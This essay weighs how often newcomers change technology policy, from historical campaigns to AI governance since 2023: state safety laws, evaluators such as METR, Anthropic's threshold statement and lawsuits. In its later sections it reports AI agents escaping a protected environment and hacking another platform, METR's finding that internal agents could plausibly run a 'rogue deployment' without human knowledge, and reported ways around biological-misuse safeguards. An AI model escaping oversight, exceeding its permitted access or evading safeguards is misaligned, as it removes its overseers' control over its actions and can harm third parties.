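Max Schrems was an Austrian law student when he complained about Facebook to Ireland's data protection regulator in June 2013. Facebook had been open to the general public since 2006 and had more than a billion users. Like thousands of other companies, it relied on Safe Harbour, a 2000 arrangement that let American companies certify that they protected Europeans' data. Edward Snowden had just revealed how much of that data American intelligence agencies could collect.

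The regulator refused to investigate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the question to the European Union's highest court. That court struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015. The case took two years and three months. European law already gave Schrems a right to privacy and a court that could enforce it, so he did not have to persuade a government, win an election or raise much money.

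The ruling changed conduct less than one might expect. Companies switched to standard contracts and kept sending data to the United States. Officials negotiated a replacement agreement in 2016, which the court struck down in 2020 in another case involving Schrems. In 2022 the American government set new limits on surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints, which led to a third agreement in 2023. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can tell whether the agencies now read fewer of Europeans' messages, so it is unknown whether the harm has decreased.

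### China and mobile phone standards

States can be late entrants too. European, American and Japanese companies wrote the early standards for mobile phones, and China paid foreign firms for technology it had not helped design. In 1998 China submitted its own third-generation standard, TD-SCDMA, to the International Telecommunication Union, which accepted it two years later as one of several standards. Hardly anyone outside China used it, and commercial service in China began only in 2009.

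China did better with the fifth generation. In November 2016, 18 years after China's first proposal, the international group that writes the standards chose polar codes for the signals that control how phones use the network. Polar codes are a method of correcting errors that a Turkish engineer, Erdal Arıkan, invented and the Chinese company Huawei championed. The group chose a rival method for the larger job of carrying users' data, but phones and networks all over the world now use polar codes.

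Two advantages made this possible. Each new generation of phones brought new standards, about once a decade, so China did not have to displace one already in use. China also had a home market large enough to keep an unpopular standard in use while its engineers gained experience. Few newcomers have a home market that large. Influence over the standard did not guarantee sales, since several governments later excluded Huawei from their networks.

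### Atomic weapons

The scientists behind the Franck Report had helped build the atomic bomb but came late to the decision on how to use it. On 11 June 1945 a committee led by the physicist James Franck at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory urged the American government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. The committee warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make international control much harder. Five days later four senior physicists advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, eight weeks after the report.

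The United States government proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946. Under the plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Countries that broke the rules would not be able to veto their punishment. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and wanted to keep its veto. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

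Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, later had more success with a smaller aim. In 1958 it proposed at the United Nations that governments should stop the weapons from spreading to more countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature ten years later. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is one of several reasons. American promises to defend allies, for example, also reduced those allies' need for a bomb. Ireland's proposal suited the countries that already had nuclear weapons, while the Baruch Plan would have required them to give up an advantage or the chance of gaining one.

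### Autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in April 2013, wants a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without further human decisions. Several of its leaders had worked on the landmine ban. The campaign began before armies had widely deployed such weapons. An early ban seemed possible because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies deployed them.

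After more than 13 years, there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. At a CCW conference in November 2026, a clear majority of countries first supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. The campaign counted 98 supporters halfway through the conference (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but every member had to consent. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By half past three in the morning, the text said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The remaining plan was to produce an "instrument" whose legal status nobody had settled. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames opposition from the United States and Russia.

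Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, concludes that willing countries will have to negotiate elsewhere, as they did on landmines. They could probably agree on a rule that way, but it would change less than the landmine treaty did if the countries that build the most advanced weapons stayed out. Most armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, but the leading military powers seem to expect autonomous weapons to be central to future wars.

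### How often campaigns change policy

People tend to remember campaigns that won or failed dramatically, so these famous cases cannot show how often a newcomer should expect to succeed. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem by choosing American policy issues at random. They drew organisations from the federal register of lobbying, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name their most recent issue. This gave them 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, ranging from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

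After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, and after four years it still had not changed on 58. Of the 40 changes, 27 were significant and 13 were modest. Policy changed on 31% of the issues in the first two years, but on only about 15% of the remaining ones in the next two. At that slower pace, it would have taken almost nine more years for policy to change on half of the issues that were left.

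Resources were a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to election campaigns won 47% of the time. According to a synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that rich organisations often opposed each other. Another is that coalitions included both large and small organisations, so when a large company won, the small consumer group on its side won too.

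This is less encouraging for newcomers than it sounds because, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out, existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so wealthy groups may only need to defend what they have. Some issues also never come up at all. Resources did seem to matter when one side had far more of them. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where the challengers had a large advantage, but on only one of the seven where the defenders did.

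The political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of a few leading interest groups do affect which policies the government adopts. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that both findings can be true, because the two sides' total spending may cancel out while a handful of established groups still get the policies they want. But Baumgartner and colleagues found that having one of Washington's 25 most powerful lobbies, as ranked by *Fortune* magazine, did not improve a side's chances.

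Allies in government helped much more than money did. Significant change followed within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the president's administration pushed for it, but on only one of the 18 where the administration defended existing policy. Presidents may choose fights they expect to win, which would make their influence look greater than it is. In one case, though, an ally made up for a lack of money. ACT UP, an AIDS group that said it had no paid staff, joined other citizen groups in asking the government to let manufacturers make cheap copies of patented AIDS drugs for Africa. The drug companies had more resources, and Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill. President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

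The study also casts doubt on how often outsiders can get people to see an issue differently, the strategy Baumgartner and Jones had described. A review of the book in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010) notes that advocates did this on only four of the 98 issues, and that the shift in perception did not cause the policy changes. Nader and the landmine campaigners both succeeded this way, so their cases may be very unusual.

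The sample comes from people who lobby Congress, so it undercounts court cases such as Schrems's. It also counts any policy change, whether or not outsiders wanted it, and doesn't measure whether conduct changed or harm fell afterward.

No similar random sample of attempts to regulate technology seems to exist. The closest is *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, which systematically selects past regulations worth studying but does not measure how often outsiders won. The evidence on treaties is broader. *Lessons for COP30* cites a 2022 review of 224 studies, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance were the only consistent exceptions. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement showed signs of making other treaties more effective. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a poor guide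 to what a typical treaty achieves.

### What the successful cases had in common

Some of these newcomers may have succeeded because a substitute existed for the technology or practice they opposed, people could measure the harm, and outsiders had a place to get a decision.

| Case | Substitute | Measurable harm | Where outsiders could get a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Other chemicals, available within years | Yes, especially after 1985 | Treaty talks that relied on scientists |
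| Car safety | Safer designs that already existed | Yes | Congress |
| Landmines | Other weapons, good enough for most armies | Yes | Talks outside the CCW |
| Data transfers | Standard contracts | No | A court |
| Mobile standards | China's own technology | Does not apply | Standards bodies open to new members |
| Use of the atomic bomb | A demonstration, which officials doubted would work | Not before its use | Nowhere, since the project was secret |
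| Baruch Plan | None that either side trusted | Yes | The Security Council, where one power could block it |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons under human control, often slower | Hardly, so far | The CCW, where any country can block it |

Measurable harm does not explain which efforts succeeded. The Baruch Plan failed even though everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima. Schrems won without showing that surveillance had hurt anyone. Measurable harm probably mattered more for CFCs and cars, where companies disputed the danger.

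Having a substitute seems more important. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, expected to sell the chemicals that replaced them, and it began supporting international limits in 1986. Nobody could offer the Soviet Union a substitute for its own bomb. The recent departures from the landmine treaty also fit this explanation, because Russia's neighbours decided that other weapons were no longer good enough to replace mines.

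The clearest difference is whether the strongest opponent could block the decision. Neither General Motors nor Facebook could veto the act of Congress or the court judgment it opposed. In the landmine case, the campaign's allies moved the talks to a forum where no country had a veto, but as a result the largest military powers ignored the treaty.

These explanations are based on a few cases whose outcomes are already known, which makes it easy to find a pattern. Baumgartner and colleagues had far more data and concluded that looking for any single predictor of policy change "is a fool's errand". The explanations do have some independent support, however. The study of the recruitment code cites Steven Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen, who argued that treaties with social aims need to serve their members' own interests, have some way to promote compliance and have strong groups campaigning for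 them. The Montreal Protocol met all three conditions. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and later paid poorer members to switch to substitutes. The landmine treaty has strong campaigners but no real penalty for leaving.

### The time from entry to rule

| Case | Technology in wide use | Entry | Rule | Time from entry to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfers | Late 2000s | June 2013 | October 2015 | 2 years 3 months |
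| Landmines | 1940s | October 1992 | December 1997 | 5 years 2 months |
| Car safety | 1920s | April 1959 | September 1966 | 7 years 5 months |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | First use in 1945 | October 1958 | July 1968 | 9 years 9 months |
| CFCs | 1950s | June 1974 | September 1987 | 13 years 3 months |
| Mobile standards | 1990s | June 1998 | November 2016 | 18 years 5 months |
| Autonomous weapons | Still spreading | April 2013 | None | More than 13 years so far |
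| Franck Report | First use in 1945 | June 1945 | None | Bomb used after 8 weeks |
| Baruch Plan | First use in 1945 | June 1946 | None | Plan effectively dead after 6 months |

The median time for the six successes is about eight and a half years. Some of the dates are debatable. Counting from Nader's book instead of his first article would cut his time to nine months, and counting to China's first accepted standard would cut its time to two years.

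Every one of these successes would have come in time to matter if change takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but none would have in a takeoff of months. The scientists in Chicago faced a similar situation, with eight weeks to change a decision that officials had almost made. *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]* concludes that legislators usually take about a political cycle or longer to respond to a new technology, so even a takeoff lasting five years or more could escape any meaningful political control. Only Schrems finished less than five years after his starting date in the table.

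Schrems was quick because the law he needed already existed. Nader's campaign moved quickly in its last nine months because he had spent years collecting evidence and the Senate was already interested. A newcomer who expects a fast takeoff would therefore do better to use existing powers, or to strengthen a campaign that is well under way, than to start campaigning for a new treaty. The times in the table measure whole campaigns, but individuals can join partway through. Someone who joined the landmine campaign in January 1997 would have seen governments sign the ban that December.

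## Newcomers in AI governance since 2023

California adopted the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models two years and ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the earlier campaigns that won a rule, only Max Schrems's court case took less time. People who took up AI governance after ChatGPT have since helped pass similar laws in two more states and built organisations that test AI models. It is harder to show that they have changed how AI companies behave, and there is hardly any evidence yet on whether they have reduced harm.

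### Four state bills

Scott Wiener, a California state senator since 2016, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required companies to test these models for catastrophic risks, be able to shut them down, and hire independent auditors. It would also have made companies liable for some disasters.

In California an organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and finding support. One sponsor of SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group founded in 2022. Another was the youth group Encode Justice, which Sneha Revanur had started in 2020, at age 15, to oppose the use of an algorithm in bail decisions. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic policy.

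Large technology companies and investors fought the bill. Wiener dropped a proposed regulator and most of the state's power to sue a company before harm occurred, but opposition continued. Tech Policy Press reports that former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi shared the industry's concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the most advanced models.

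Newsom then asked a group of academics to recommend an approach, and Wiener drew on their work for SB 53. The privacy organisation EPIC calls it a pared-down SB 1047 without several of the testing and safety requirements. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, along with a new group, the Secure AI Project. It was co-founded by Thomas Woodside, who had argued in 2022 that talking to policymakers might be worthwhile even if AGI was close.

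Legislators weakened SB 53 further before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The amendments also let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models for internal use, as long as they send the state a confidential summary. That change matters most in a fast takeoff, which would begin with models that only the developer uses.

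The bill passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 59 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

There is good evidence that newcomers helped. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits Wiener and the three sponsors with leading a campaign of several years. The organisation was itself a sponsor and had reason to praise the campaign, but KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* also describes Encode as a main force behind a coalition of more than 20 organisations. It is less clear whether the bill needed the newcomers to pass. It was mild, Anthropic supported it, Meta called it a step in the right direction and the governor had asked for advice on how to regulate, so it might have passed without them. However, they had also helped to put the subject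 on the agenda with SB 1047.

One newcomer's influence is clearer in New York. Alex Bores, a computer scientist who joined the State Assembly in January 2023, wrote the RAISE Act with Andrew Gounardes, a more experienced state senator. When California's law passed, an article in the San Francisco Public Press suggested that the New York bill might have withstood company lobbying better. But Governor Kathy Hochul secured changes that brought the bill close to California's law before she signed it in December 2025. The final version no longer banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. When Bores ran for Congress, he became the first target of Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

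Without Bores, New York might well have no such law. But the same companies already had to comply with California's, so his law adds little except a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says legislators modelled much of it on the California and New York laws. The Secure AI Project campaigned for the bill, and its policy director told WIRED that AI companies "grade their own homework" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois SB 315 Heads to Governor*.

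| Bill | Outcome | Independent audits | Deadline for reporting most serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Yes | 72 hours |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | No | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 | 72 hours |

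Proposals to require audits failed in California before succeeding in Illinois. New York's legislature had also initially passed a similar requirement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). This fits Kingdon's finding that people who keep a proposal ready can use a later opportunity, in this case in another state.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but its head of global affairs told WIRED that the company now wants a series of similar state laws. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and harm to open-source work, according to Particle News. Campaigners may have changed what the companies consider acceptable, and the companies may also have found that these laws cost them little. The heaviest duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500 million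 in annual revenue, for whom a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

The laws have changed the rules more than they have changed what companies do. The leading companies had published safety frameworks before any state required it, and they still decide most of what the frameworks contain. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if necessary in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company keeps its own promises, so a company with weak promises could pass. The first audits will come after 2027, the year in which Lifland and his co-authors expect a superhuman AI researcher.

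### The UK institute and METR

The British government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, grew out of a taskforce set up earlier in 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had never run a government body, chaired the taskforce. He had published an essay in the Financial Times in April 2023 calling for a slower race to "God-like AI", and the government appointed him two months later.

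The best evidence that the institute has changed companies' conduct concerns specific weaknesses in their AI products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. The institute's effect on larger decisions is harder to see, and it has no legal power to stop a release. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute says this result supports the "Critical" rating for cyber risk that OpenAI had already given both models.

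METR became independent in 2023, after its team had spent a year inside another research organisation. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had previously worked at OpenAI, so she was new to running an evaluator but not to AI. The team helped develop the idea that a company should say in advance which dangerous abilities would make it add safeguards or stop. When Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, it thanked the team for its help. Other companies followed, and SB 53 later required large developers to publish a safety framework. The idea may be METR's largest influence, although company staff and other researchers were working on similar ones.

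More recently, AI companies have given METR access that no law required. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators studied the companies' most capable internal models. They concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR made public a risk that outsiders could not have assessed themselves.

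METR's reviews have also preceded changes to what companies publish. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, then reviewed a revised version from 3 March and expected the company to update the public report to match. In May, METR expected similar changes to Anthropic's report on automated research. This is reasonable evidence that METR influences what companies write, but a company can describe a risk better without reducing it.

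Access on a company's terms also limits METR's independence. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could redact any part of it or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. But an evaluator that can lose its access still has a reason to be careful about what it says.

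### Anthropic's threshold statement

In November 2026, METR and Anthropic both made statements about whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the relevant threshold in the company's safety policy. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise have made in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration. A company could also meet it with a single model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, but Anthropic says it does not seem close to that.

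| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR said |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended prospectus says Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR writes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic says it does not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met it, but is uncertain |
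| 10 November | A second amendment says Anthropic has met it |

Anthropic said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models, so the statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible.

Anthropic's decision came five days after METR's review, but the review did not necessarily cause it. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had warned that it might soon meet the threshold. It also had the right to redact METR's text, so it must have seen the text before the public did. And METR was judging models from July, while Anthropic was judging models it had yet to build. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

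METR's clearest contribution was to inform the public, who would otherwise have had only Anthropic's own account of how fast its research was going. But Zinner notes that Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and Anthropic says it based its decision on those forecasts.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and doing more research on security and alignment. It also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

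### A bill, a lawsuit and a public statement

Other newcomers have tried to stop the most advanced AI instead of testing it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has been in Congress since 1991, and Representative Greg Casar, who arrived in January 2023, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

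Congress has not passed it. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Democrats won back control of Congress that month, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, so some regulation has become more likely. But President Trump could veto a ban, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

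On 12 November four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, is not new to such disputes. The other plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. It relies on a California law against unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI among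 the practices the complaint calls unlawful.

Like Schrems, the plaintiffs are using an existing law and court. But Schrems could point to a specific right, whereas no court has yet held that building AGI is unlawful. Private plaintiffs under the California law must also show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response. If a judge lets the case proceed far enough, it may still force companies to disclose documents or explain their safety measures under oath.

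Six days later, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against Anthropic, just before the company's IPO. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers, and of weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Guillaume Verdon (known online as Beff Jezos), who campaigns for faster AI development, also signed.

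*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic sold its shares on 19 November as planned, raising more than $81 billion in the largest such sale ever. If the organisers hoped to deter investors, they had little visible success. The statement may have damaged Anthropic's reputation among researchers it wants to hire, but nobody has measured that. The statement also made no specific demand, so it will be hard to judge later whether it worked.

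### The six-week training delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws on risk assessments, outside testing and the pace of AI development, and describes steps Anthropic has already taken. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the delay. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He had called for slower progress in September, before the lawsuit and the statement, so there is no good reason to credit either with the delay.

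He considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project instead estimated how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median delay of two to three days, though he thinks the model underestimates it a little. By that estimate, dangerous AI arrives about one day later for every two to three weeks Anthropic waits.

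The gain is small because research continues during the delay. Existing models keep helping staff find better methods, which the company can use when training begins. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. This would slow the feedback loop with each new model, so it could have a larger effect than the delay despite being much shorter.

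| Measure | Median delay in the AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Waiting 14 days with each new model, throughout a takeoff | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with every improvement, from January 2027 | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

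These numbers come from forecasters who campaign for a much longer slowdown, and Lifland says the results for the 60-to-90-day wait are highly uncertain. The numbers also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its model from theft, the delay could prevent serious harm even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day. Still, the example shows that a campaign can change what companies do without changing the outcome much. In the forecasters' model, a six-week pause by every company might postpone dangerous capabilities by less than a week.

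The waiting periods may be an example of a company adopting an idea from outsiders. Lifland's group wrote about such delays before Amodei proposed them, and he wants a law to require them. But he may have come to the idea independently, since it follows naturally from worrying about AI that builds better AI.

### Who still makes the largest decisions

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think newcomers have little power. Anthropic decided when to train its next model and what METR could publish. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the trust that is supposed to protect the company's public mission. Even the event that did most to draw attention to AI risk in September was the resignation of an insider, the Anthropic researcher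 Jacob Coxon, who said he feared human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies' chief executives then attracted even more attention by calling for a slowdown.

The American executive branch holds the other decisive power. Only the Commerce Department has forced a leading company to withdraw its best models, which it did in June. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request until July. No state law, evaluator or campaign has done anything comparable. The executive branch could also weaken what newcomers have won. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

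This counterargument is strong for decisions that must be made within days, but weaker for the preparations they depend on. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 so that it could assess the model's capabilities. It had no institute dedicated to such assessments until it founded one in November 2023. Amodei's proposed law would make companies accept licensed outside testers and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous models. If Congress passed it, a few executives and officials would still make the final decisions, but they would need many more people who know how to test an AI system and are free to report what they find.
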